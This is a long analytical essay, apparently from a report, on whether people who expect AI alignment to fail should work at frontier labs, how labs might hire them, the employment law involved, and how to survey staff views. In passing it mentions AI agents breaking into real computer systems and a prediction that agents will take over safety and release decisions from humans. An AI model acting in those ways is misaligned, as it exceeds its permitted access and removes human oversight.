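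Evaluators can also warn governments about the industry as a whole, as Apollo Research, another evaluator, did in November 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how labs are gradually delegating AI research to AI agents, and predicts that the agents will also take over safety assessments and release decisions until no human is involved. It advises policymakers on how to monitor the change. A lab employee may know more about how far the delegation has gone at one company, but would have trouble publishing the details.

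Someone in government can help write rules that bind every lab, including those that would never hire a pessimist. The Forum writer considers policy and technical governance the most urgent and neglected work. But officials need political support before they can require anything, while an employee can sometimes fix a problem the same afternoon.

Public writers and independent researchers have the most freedom but the least access. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that some researchers believe their work matters less if they can't access the models. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that many kinds of safety research don't require a frontier model. Outside researchers can often use an older system to study why a training method might fail, but it's harder for them to show that a lab's newest model is already failing in that way.

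### Working for restraint

Pessimists who think nobody can solve alignment soon enough often hope for capability restraint. The argument for pursuing it from outside is that a slowdown would restrain the labs, so they have strong incentives to resist it. Carlsmith replies that a lab can help too, for instance by sharing evidence of danger.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. This shows that insiders, even senior ones, can openly support restraint. But they asked for the ability to slow down later, which is much less than the immediate halt that many pessimists want.

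Coxon's resignation shows what someone can do by leaving. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so the posts may not have changed his mind. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also attributes part of the surge in public attention to lab chief executives who called for a slowdown in the following days.

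Coxon's resignation is difficult to square with the view that pessimists should never join, because it made news as the departure of an insider who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Halberstadt sees this as a reason to join, arguing that resigning over a specific decision, ideally together with colleagues, carries more weight than saying that one could have had the job. Halberstadt advises recruits to state publicly, before they start, what would make them leave.

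The Forum writer doubts that insiders will be able to sound the alarm at the right moment. Labs may share the most important information only with senior staff, and an employee who speaks out once is unlikely to see sensitive research again. There may also be no single piece of evidence that would convince outsiders, which tempts the employee to keep waiting for clearer evidence.

In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander objects that this approach has no plan for what happens if the race continues. He supports working for a global pause but wants a backup, in which the leading companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their lead allows, perhaps two months or six, and use very advanced AI to work on alignment. He calls this dangerous and says it would need the best possible alignment teams. He argues that if worried employees all quit, they would weaken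 the backup while doing little or nothing to make a global pause more likely.

Someone who is sure that six months could never be enough will not be persuaded. But the backup ends with a company deciding whether its superintelligence is safe to release, and even that person might want a pessimist present for that decision.

### Where alignment could be solved

Much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about who could solve alignment. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, replied to the Forum writer that the case against joining fails if labs have even a 20% chance of creating an aligned superintelligence, because raising that chance to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person.

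Another commenter answered with an example in which nonprofit researchers would eventually solve the problem with 80% probability if they had enough time. A recruit who helps the lab may also speed it up and leave the nonprofits less time. The figures fit a simple model in which the two efforts are independent and either one is enough:

P(solved) = 1 − (1 − L)(1 − N)

L is the lab's chance of success, here 0.2, and N is the nonprofits' chance, here 0.8. An improvement at the lab matters only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail. A setback for the nonprofits matters in the 80% of cases where the lab fails, so point for point it counts four times as much. A recruit who adds 0.01 percentage points to the lab's chance therefore does net harm if the extra speed lowers the nonprofits' chance by more than 0.0025 points.

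If the nonprofits' chance is only 10%, the speed-up has to reduce that chance by more than about 0.011 points to outweigh the same gain, over four times the earlier threshold. The advice never to join is therefore much easier to defend for someone who expects the solution to come from outside. The commenter who favoured joining said opponents should admit this instead of presenting their advice as common sense for anyone who worries about extinction.

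The two then identified where they disagreed. One expected successful alignment to look like normal deep learning work and thought theoretical approaches were almost certain to fail. The other, a sceptic of the labs, thought they were only pretending to work on the problem, but admitted to knowing more about corporate behaviour than about the technical question. The sceptic also suspected that people believe in the labs' methods because this lets them take well-paid jobs without guilt. The first had heard a similar accusation made against people who prefer a pleasant research job at a nonprofit.

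Many pessimists would put both chances low. For them, a few hundredths of a point matter less than whether their choice makes a halt more likely, and the model leaves that out.

### If the company does more good than harm

If the company does good, the multiplier argument favours joining, because a stronger company is then a benefit. Safety research that improves its products is then a benefit too. But M measures the effect of making the company a little stronger, which can differ from the effect of the company as a whole. Someone could be glad that Anthropic exists and still think that an even faster Anthropic would push its rivals to hurry. So Carlsmith's tentative judgement that the company does more good than harm does not show whether another recruit's help with its models would be good.

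The worry about credibility still applies whenever people trust a company more than it deserves. A fairly careful company might be more dangerous in this respect than a reckless one, because lawmakers are more likely to believe it when it says it needs no further rules.

The talent drain is a reason to stay outside even an admirable lab if a pessimist would do more good at METR or in government. This reason varies from person to person, so it cannot support the answer "always No". Someone whose best alternative is unrelated to AI gives up much less by joining.

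A company's good intentions may strengthen the argument for pushing for restraint from outside it. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic's distrust of its competitors makes it hard for the company to support a rule that would cost it its lead, and that it may struggle to tell sound objections to such a rule from its own commercial interest. An outsider can support the rule without deciding which company deserves to lead.

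## The employer's objections to selecting staff for their beliefs

A manager at a lab could agree that the company needs to hear from pessimists and still refuse to count pessimism in an applicant's favour. Managers have to fill posts with people who can do the work. A belief is also hard to check and easy to fake, and asking about it can cause legal trouble.

### Hiring for skill

*Organizational alignment*, a post on keeping staff committed to an employer's goals, describes a rule that many managers would recognise, which is to "mostly just hire whoever is most competent" and give a little extra weight to shared values. It also argues that commitment matters more as a person gains power over decisions. A lab that followed this advice would be most cautious about hiring pessimists for the roles where their objections would have the most influence. However, a pessimist can share the company's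 aims and doubt only its methods.

Managers who hire for skill can argue that a candidate's beliefs about alignment are a poor predictor of how useful their criticism will be. A pessimist who thinks no current method could handle superintelligence may be unable to tell whether next month's monitoring test has a bug. An optimistic engineer who has repaired such tests for years might find the bug in an afternoon.

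Selecting staff for their beliefs also shrinks the pool of candidates. In the comments on *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao wrote that hiring is "way harder" for a company that insists on shared beliefs, and that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year. A company growing that fast has little time to look for people with unusual beliefs.

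Labs already consider more than skill when hiring, however. Every applicant to Anthropic has a culture interview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* reports that the interview also covers applicants' worldview. Anthropic's managers therefore can't easily object to asking about beliefs in general. They could argue that an applicant's priorities affect how the person will act under pressure and a forecast about alignment does not, but their interview already covers more than priorities.

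### Effort and loyalty

Managers may also worry that people who expect failure won't work hard to prevent it. Leogao remarked that "people obviously avoid working on things they believe are completely doomed". This applies less to someone who thinks the work can still improve the odds. A researcher who could raise the chance of success from 5% to 6% has more reason to try than one who expects a 95% chance whatever they do. Burnout may be the bigger problem, since leogao also wrote that people who care a lot about extinction often end up very stressed and leave OpenAI.

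A pessimist may also come to think their main duty lies outside the company. Something similar happened, with the beliefs reversed, at Epoch AI, a research group that forecasts AI progress. In April 2025 three of its staff, who were less worried about AI risk than many of its supporters, left to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work. Leong, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought forecasting groups should be able to hire people with diverse views to counter bias, but said this works only if the less worried ones don't use what they learn to speed up AI. A lab could fear that a pessimist might use what they learn to campaign against it or pass on its secrets.

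A commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, replied that Epoch had to either accept that people with different views will act differently, or hire only people with the approved views and get forecasts that repeat those views. Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that some people disagree with the usual views about AI risk and still don't want to speed AI up. A lab can similarly look for a pessimist who will keep its secrets and accept being overruled on most decisions. It can ask applicants about that conduct directly, whatever they believe about alignment.

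### Colleagues who stop listening

If colleagues know that the lab hired someone for their pessimism, they will expect that person to object. Suppose a safety plan has a 20% chance of being flawed, and a reviewer objects to 95% of flawed plans and 90% of sound ones. An objection from this reviewer raises the chance of a flaw only to about 21%. An objection from a second reviewer, who opposes 60% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones, would raise it to 60%. Colleagues would be right to take little notice of the first reviewer's objections, though that reviewer's rare approval would lower the chance of a flaw to about 11%.

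The label "pessimist" could do harm if colleagues assume that a careful critic objects to everything. The lab could reduce this risk by keeping the reason for the hire private and recording which of the critic's objections turned out to be correct.

Pessimists may also be wrong. Their central prediction is about systems that do not exist yet, so a mistaken pessimist could object for years with nothing to settle the argument. Each objection takes colleagues' time, and in a race some will delay a release. Managers who believe their company is the most responsible one, like the Anthropic staff Zarkesh described, will count that delay as a loss for safety as well as revenue. A commenter on the post where leogao wrote was worried that people at so many companies believe this about their own, so managers have some reason to let a doubter check that belief.

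### How a deliberate search would work

A lab that decided to hire pessimists would first choose the role, because reviewing releases takes different skills from building deliberately misaligned models for research. It would then write down which doubt its current staff lack. For example, it might want someone who thinks people won't be able to check alignment research done by AI.

Advertising the job would miss many candidates, since leogao reports that lots of people worried about extinction "just refuse to join" OpenAI. Recommendations from current staff would tend to bring in people who already agree with them. The recruiter would have to approach academic critics, people who had left a lab or turned one down, and researchers at places such as MIRI, METR and Apollo Research. Some would want a guarantee that they could keep writing in public, as Carlsmith did.

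The recruiter would next read what the candidates had written. Anthropic already invites applicants to list "an insightful blog post" as evidence of ability on its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*. A recruiter looking for pessimists would also check when a post was written. If a candidate explained in 2023, before any lab rewarded such views, why a particular training method would stop working, the post is better evidence of what they believed than an interview answer. A dated forecast is more useful still, because the lab can compare it with what happened and learn something about the candidate's judgement. But many good researchers don't publish their opinions, and some who do will have changed their minds since.

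A few days before the interview, the lab could send candidates one of its real safety plans. The interviewer could then ask which step they expect to fail first, which is hard to answer without understanding the plan. The interviewer could also ask what result in the next six months would change their mind, since someone with a worked-out objection should be able to name one. To address the worry about loyalty, the interviewer could ask what they would do if the company overruled them.

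Faking is easiest when the interviewer asks about beliefs or feelings. An applicant wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had told Anthropic's interviewer they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and that they thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Anyone who reads that post knows what to say. The Decoder reports that some applicants also spend an average of $4,600 on coaching, which current OpenAI and Anthropic employees provide anonymously. A founder of a coaching company told Bloomberg, according to Axios, that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises a salary by $200,000.

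Applicants can also practice easily. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) encourages them to rehearse their answers with Claude, and one of its sample prompts asks for a study guide that includes AI safety concepts. The company forbids AI help in live interviews unless it says otherwise, but by then an applicant could have learned to express doubts convincingly.

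A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Among the applicants who pass as pessimists, the share who really are pessimists is

Genuine share = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·g·s)

where

- b is the share of all applicants who are pessimists
- t is the chance that a real pessimist passes the lab's check
- g is the share of the other applicants who pretend
- s is the chance that a pretender passes.

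Suppose that 10% of applicants are pessimists and the lab believes whatever applicants say. If 5% of the others pretend to be pessimists, 69% of the apparent pessimists are genuine. If the lab's preference becomes known and 30% pretend, the figure falls to 27%. If the lab then also requires old writing that shows the same view, and half of the genuine pessimists but only 5% of the pretenders can produce it, the genuine share rises to 79%, but the lab turns away half of the genuine pessimists.

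The check would also weaken over time. Once students learned that pessimistic essays help people get jobs, some would start writing them years before they applied.

### What the law allows an employer to ask

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, so the laws of California and Britain matter most.

California protects political activity more clearly than belief. Section 1101 of its Labor Code bars employers from having a policy that stops employees from taking part in politics or that tends to control their political activities or affiliations (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1101*). Section 1102 bars employers from threatening to dismiss employees to make them take up or avoid any political activity (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102*, 2024). Both sections refer to employees, but section 98.6 also protects job applicants from discrimination over such activity.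 SHRM, an association of human-resources managers, calls California's rules on political speech vague and notes that the state's main anti-discrimination law does not list political belief.

Whether RLHF will fail on more capable models is a technical judgement, and an interviewer can probably ask about it as safely as about any other engineering question. Campaigning for a ban on superintelligence is much more likely to count as political activity, which courts have defined broadly, according to Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester*. A lab that refused to hire campaigners would run an obvious legal risk, and one that preferred them might run a similar risk, because rewarding one kind of activism could also tend to control employees' political activity. Neither policy has been tested in court in the case of AI risk, and Legal Aid at Work's *Your Right as an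 Employee to Engage in Political Activity* warns that this area of law is still evolving.

In Britain the Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. The test for them comes from a 2009 appeal, Grainger plc v Nicholson. Tim Nicholson believed that humanity was heading for catastrophic climate change and that people had a moral duty to act. He brought a discrimination claim after his employer made him redundant, and said that the belief influenced his choice of home, how he travelled and what he ate, as Brightmine's *Grainger plc and others v Nicholson EAT/0219/09* recounts. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify for protection. Seery (2026), in *London Ambulance Service NHS Trust v Garrett [2026] EAT 77*, lists the five conditions that a belief must meet:

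- The person genuinely holds it.
- It is a belief, and not an opinion or viewpoint based on the present state of information.
- It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
- It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
- It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, is compatible with human dignity and does not conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

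Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, thinks everyone has a duty to help prevent it and has changed careers for that reason holds a belief much like Nicholson's. A risk estimate alone seems a weaker basis for legal protection. In X v Y, a case about Covid-19, an employment judge ruled that an employee's fear of infection was partly a reaction to a threat and partly an opinion based on present information. Local Government Lawyer's *Fear of catching Covid-19 not a philosophical belief* reports that the judge also found the belief too narrow, because it concerned protecting herself and her partner. A pessimist's fear for all of humanity would not be too narrow in that way, but a judge might still treat it as a reaction to a threat and an opinion based on present information.

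*The Grainger case* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2010) noted that the ruling did not entirely settle how protected beliefs relate to scientific evidence. The pessimist most useful to a lab would readily change their mind after a good experiment, but that readiness makes their view look more like an opinion based on present information than a protected belief.

The 2026 Garrett appeal suggests another difficulty. The tribunal distinguished an ambulance worker's belief about how people ought to treat each other from his view that systemic racism does not exist. It held that the view did not express the belief, partly because someone could hold the same belief and take the opposite view. A tribunal could apply the same reasoning to a pessimist. Even if the law protected the conviction that nobody may gamble with humanity's survival, it might not protect pessimism about a lab's methods, because someone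 with that conviction could still think the methods will work.

Wanting labs to stop may count as a political opinion. Spencer West's *Tribunal Rules* (2024) reports that an employment tribunal found support for Brexit to be a political opinion that the Equality Act did not protect. Cintra's *The AI Conscientious Objector* describes an employee who objected on principle to an AI training session, and notes that no tribunal has yet ruled on whether opposition to AI can be a protected belief.

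If the Equality Act protects pessimism as a belief, a lab that favours pessimists might face claims from optimists it turned down for not sharing that belief, because the Act also covers the lack of a belief. The Act has a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a particular belief, but it is untested whether a safety reviewer's job would qualify.

### Judging the argument instead of the belief

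Advocates can avoid many of these problems by dropping the test of belief. A lab could recruit from a wider range of places, such as MIRI, computer security and university departments that are sceptical of its methods, without ever asking candidates how likely they think catastrophe is. People from different backgrounds will probably disagree more than people from the same few graduate programmes. The lab could then ask all candidates to criticise its safety plan and judge them by the quality of their criticism.

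Asking candidates to criticise a plan meets the objection that skill should come first, because finding flaws is a skill. It also makes faking much less of a problem, since an optimist who pretends to be a pessimist and finds a serious flaw has still found it. It should reduce the legal risk too, because the interviewer would be assessing work rather than beliefs. However, a candidate who criticises the plan well for an afternoon without believing the criticism may drop it once hired, as a devil's advocate can.

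Choosing the judges is also difficult, because managers who believe in the plan may give low marks to criticism of an assumption they all share. The lab could remove candidates' names, have someone from an outside evaluator also mark the answers, and ask each judge to record a score before any discussion.

A later interview could still undo the result. The Decoder reports that failing Anthropic's culture interview almost always ends an application, but also that the company expects candidates to think critically about it. A lab could check whether its interviewers reject the strongest critics of its plan more often than other candidates with equally good technical results.

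## How much pessimism the labs already contain

If most pessimists never apply to a lab, it could treat every candidate fairly and still end up with a staff who nearly all expect its safety plan to work. But a lab that already employs plenty of pessimists has little reason to seek out more. Lab employees have sounded so worried in public since September 2026 that people could easily assume the labs are full of pessimists.

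### How a workforce comes to agree

In 1987 the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model to explain why people in the same organisation tend to resemble each other. People apply to organisations whose outlook they share (attraction), managers hire those who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Schneider thought that staff would grow more alike over time, and that the organisation might then struggle to adapt when circumstances changed.

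An invented example shows roughly how strong the effect could be. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, made up of pessimists, optimists, and moderates who are worried but expect the methods to work with enough effort. A lab hires the same proportion of applicants from each group, but pessimists are the least likely to apply. Every year, 30% of the pessimists it hired leave, compared with 10% of its other hires.

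| | In the field | Share who apply | Applicants | Still there after three years, if the lab hired every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | 200 | 5% | 10 | 3.4 |
| Moderates | 300 | 20% | 60 | 43.7 |
| Optimists | 500 | 40% | 200 | 145.8 |
| Pessimists' share | 20% | | 3.7% | 1.8% |

Most of the change happens before anyone at the lab has made a decision. The application rates alone cut the pessimists' share from 20% to 3.7%, and attrition then roughly halves it. The same calculation works for any rates if it uses odds, meaning the number of pessimists divided by the number of everyone else:

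Odds among staff = odds in the field × A × H × R^t

where

- A is the pessimists' application rate divided by everyone else's
- H is the same ratio for the chance that an applicant gets the job
- R is the same ratio for the chance that an employee stays another year
- t is the number of years since the lab hired the group.

In the example, the odds in the field are 0.25, A is 5% divided by 32.5%, H is 1, and R is 70% divided by 90%. After three years, the odds are about 0.018.

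Deliberately hiring pessimists means raising H. By the formula, this lab would have to accept pessimists at 6.5 times the rate of other applicants to make them 20% of its hires, and at nearly 14 times the rate to make them 20% of the group after three years. With 27 places to fill, the higher rate means hiring about nine of the ten pessimists who applied, however good they were. A lab in this position would do better to persuade more pessimists to apply, or to find out why they leave.

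The example follows a single year's hires. If a lab doubled in size every year, as an OpenAI employee said OpenAI roughly had, most of its staff would be recent hires, so pessimists would stay at about 3% of the total.

The real rates could be very different, and the evidence that each step happens at all comes mostly from individuals. The same OpenAI employee said many people worried about extinction refuse to join the company. Anthropic's staff could use its culture interview to select for outlook, whether or not they do. The evidence on attrition includes video testimonials that the nonprofit Palisade Research collected from current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report from September 2026, says the researchers described labs as celebrating people who build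 new models more than people who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said she had found it increasingly hard to shape the technology's direction before leaving. Someone can leave for that reason without doubting that alignment will work, so these accounts are weak evidence of how much faster pessimists leave than other people.

Self-selection may also differ between labs. Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, which should attract worried people and put off some optimists. If such a lab drew applications from 40% of the moderates, 10% of the optimists and still 5% of the pessimists, moderates would make up 67% of its hires and pessimists less than 6%. Most of its staff would then be worried about AI, but very few would expect the lab's methods to fail.

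### What staff said in September 2026

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, several people who still worked there agreed with him. A recruiter can learn more from what Hubinger admitted about methods in his reply than from his estimate of more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Common Dreams noted that he considered the risk from present models low.

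Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that nobody can yet align AI reliably. According to Nolan, he said researchers do have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Anna Wang, who had moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, wrote that there was not yet a viable scientific plan for the risks of AI that improves itself. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected Wang's post with those of eight other current and former lab staff and executives.

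Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to put on literal extinction, but thought that at the current pace humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment research engineer there, said in one of the Palisade videos that the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". In another, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

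Some of the worry came from people whose main job is not safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs seems "absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A few hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and that he was not sure, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Clark's worry is very mild, but a count of "worried insiders" would treat it the same as Marks's.

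Few of these statements meet the definition of alignment pessimism. A researcher can say that nobody yet knows how to solve a problem and still expect to solve it. Marks's statement comes closer because it describes current methods, but a method that fails one time in ten is unreliable and will still probably work. Nobody in this group said publicly that they expected their own lab's approach to fail, though some may expect this.

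It is also hard to tell how many colleagues they speak for. Wang called the worry "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and expected very many colleagues across the industry would too. But people know their own teams best, and several of these speakers work or worked on safety, where worry is presumably more common. They also chose to speak, mostly in reply to a post that was already famous.

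The statements may exaggerate or understate the worry. Critics quoted by VandeHei and Allen suspect the labs of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. That explanation fits badly with Hubinger's post, since admitting to having no plan would not obviously make a company more attractive to investors. Anthropic also reportedly intends to warn investors in its share offering documents that advanced AI could pose existential risks, although companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Coxon thought executives and senior researchers were instead softening their language for the press and expressing fear in private. VandeHei and Allen had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly concerned.

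### Senior staff and the typical employee

Marks claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If worry drove people out of the labs, senior employees would probably be less concerned, because worried people would leave before they were promoted. Senior employees may be more worried because they have seen more unreleased models, or because they joined when their lab was smaller and its recruits cared more about safety. They may also feel freer to say what they think. Whatever the reason, Marks's claim is evidence that a lab can keep worried people for years. It is weaker evidence that a lab can keep pessimists, who have less reason to stay than frightened colleagues who think the lab's work is the best hope.

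According to Nolan, Coxon, who had worked at both companies, said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks well but are locked in a race to get there first. This fits the idea that the two labs attract different people, but it is one person's view of two large companies, given while he was criticising both.

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith had the impression that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the median employee there. He expected this difference to affect how much he emphasised misalignment compared with other threats, such as AI-powered authoritarianism. His impression is the closest thing to an estimate of the typical employee's view. If it was right, the median employee was probably some way short of the strict definition of a pessimist, since Carlsmith does not clearly meet it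 himself. But he formed the impression from outside the company, months before AI agents from several labs broke into real computer systems.

Even an accurate median would not establish how many staff are pessimists. Two companies could have the same median view even if 2% of staff were pessimists at one and 45% at the other.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement in which lab employees asked the US government to help control the pace of AI development, is closer to a head count. It had 1,134 signatories on the day it came out in July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and its page later showed 1,171. By August the count had reached 1,224, according to The Attack Surface, a newsletter by the researcher Severin Field, and in September Nolan put it at more than 1,300.

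The signatories ask for technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want these because leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

The page lists signatories' employers but gives no totals by company. Of the twenty people it displays most prominently, eight work at Anthropic, four at Google or Google DeepMind, four at OpenAI or its foundation, three at Meta and one at Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company. These twenty are mostly executives and well-known scientists, so the proportions are little guide to the other signatories. A proper comparison of the labs would require the number of signatures from each and the number of staff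 who had a chance to sign.

Even a full breakdown of the signatories would not show how many are pessimists. They ask only for the option of slowing down later, so someone confident that researchers can solve alignment in three years has good reason to sign if AI progress might otherwise leave only one year. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement, so their employees who signed it were agreeing with management.

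Signatories gave very different reasons in their comments. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities, which is a worry about misuse. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, wanted time to understand changes across society. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, considered US support vital to the liberties of the free world. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, but thought going slower would give people time to make it go well.

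Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, came closest to doubting the methods. Carroll feared that efforts to reduce the risks of misuse and misalignment might not keep up with the pace of development. A slowdown could address that fear, since it is about whether the work will be ready in time. A stricter pessimist, who thinks the present methods would fail however long people worked on them, might sign for lack of a better option or refuse because the request is too weak.

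### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can reach people who would never post about their fears, and several have asked AI researchers to estimate the risk. The best known are a series by the research group AI Impacts. In its 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that people had lost control of advanced AI, even though the first question already covered that case. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that the difference might be due only to different people answering the two questions. In the same survey, 69% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016.

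AI Impacts asked again in 2023, when 1,321 people answered the version of the question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. A mean so far above the median implies a very worried minority. The less worried half of respondents gave 5% or less, so the more worried half must have averaged at least 27%:

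(16.2 − 0.5 × 5) / 0.5 = 27.4

This means many AI researchers were already more worried in 2023 than Hubinger's "more than 10%" necessarily implies. But a researcher could answer 27% because of worries about misuse, and the survey is now three years old.

Researchers look much less alarmed when the question is open-ended. In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked 4,260 researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that this was before the arrival of models trained to reason at length. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the answers suggest that researchers mostly are not concerned about that threat. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance when asked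 about it and name a more immediate problem when asked for their main worry. Staff at a lab might do the same, which is a reason to be careful with any survey that asks only for a percentage.

Opinion seems to have moved since then, at least on policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In Field's interviews with 25 researchers, 20 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Both findings show concern about where development is heading, but they do not measure how many of these people think present alignment methods will fail, since many could want a slowdown to give those methods time to work.

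These results do not separate frontier lab staff from other AI researchers, and the labs may attract an unusual group. Such selection can have a large effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience at a Harvard event gave an average risk estimate of 50.5% before the discussion started, about three times the average among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and also to differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress. People also choose to work at a lab, and nobody can correct the general surveys for that choice without knowing whether it makes lab staff more or less pessimistic than other researchers.

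In 2021 Rob Bensinger asked a narrower group, people who work on AI risk, for their estimates. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one person recalled answering a 2020 survey of AI safety and strategy researchers. They had given some outcomes a 65% chance while expecting respected colleagues to say 10%, and had felt uneasy about making the community look weird, even though they believed the survey was anonymous. If specialists felt that way among themselves, some lab staff would probably soften their answers to a survey run by their employer.

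Moderate worry is common at the labs, and people there express it under their own names. How many expect present methods to fail is unknown. In a lab with 1,000 researchers, the rates in the first example would leave 18 pessimists, whereas a staff that matched the field would include 200. Either way, the lab would have hundreds of moderates to sign statements and reply to Coxon. The case for recruiting pessimists on purpose is much stronger if the true number is closer to 18.

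## How viewpoint diversity on AI risk could be measured

No frontier AI developer appears to publish how many of its staff expect its alignment plan to fail, or how widely their risk estimates differ. A lab could measure both with a short survey, but it would have to word the questions to distinguish pessimists from people who are merely worried, and persuade staff to answer honestly.

### What to ask

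People mean different things by "p(doom)", so a survey has to define the catastrophe and give a date. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues did both in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a project the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. They asked for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

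The project brought together 11 "concerned" people (AI safety researchers or other researchers who knew the subject well) and 11 "sceptics", most of them superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). By the end, the median estimate was 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the sceptics. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low well-being, they were 40% and 30%. The same people can appear far apart or close together depending on the date and the definition, so a lab should choose one version of the question and use it every year.

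Even a well-defined percentage may not show how much the person knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, but the true chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Similarly, an expert who says 25% may have strong evidence both for and against a catastrophe, or almost no evidence. Lohn recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong it is that it won't.

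To find alignment pessimists, a lab also has to ask about its own plan. It could ask: "Suppose the company builds a system that is better at AI research than its best researchers, and relies on the alignment methods in its current plan. What is the chance that the system does what the company intends, or that the company notices and corrects the problem in time?" Asking people to suppose the system exists removes disagreement about when it will arrive. Anyone who answers below 50% expects the present methods to fail, whatever their risk estimate for the next decade. The lab could then ask them which part of the plan they expect to fail first.

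The remaining question is what evidence would change the answer. A vague reply such as "better interpretability" is hard to compare with anyone else's, so the lab could offer everyone the same possible result. For example, the company might plant flaws in alignment research done by AI and see whether its reviewers catch at least nine in ten. Each person would say how likely that result is, and what chance they would give the plan if it happened. The surveyor can work out the rest:

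P(plan works, if the result doesn't happen) = (P(plan works) − P(result) × P(plan works, if the result happens)) / (1 − P(result))

Suppose a pessimist gives the plan a 20% chance of working and the reviewers a 30% chance of passing the test, and would raise the plan's chance to 45% if they passed. Then a failed test should lower it to about 9%. If the pessimist had said 80% instead of 45%, the formula would produce a negative number, so the three answers would contradict each other and the surveyor should ask again.

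### Which questions separate the camps

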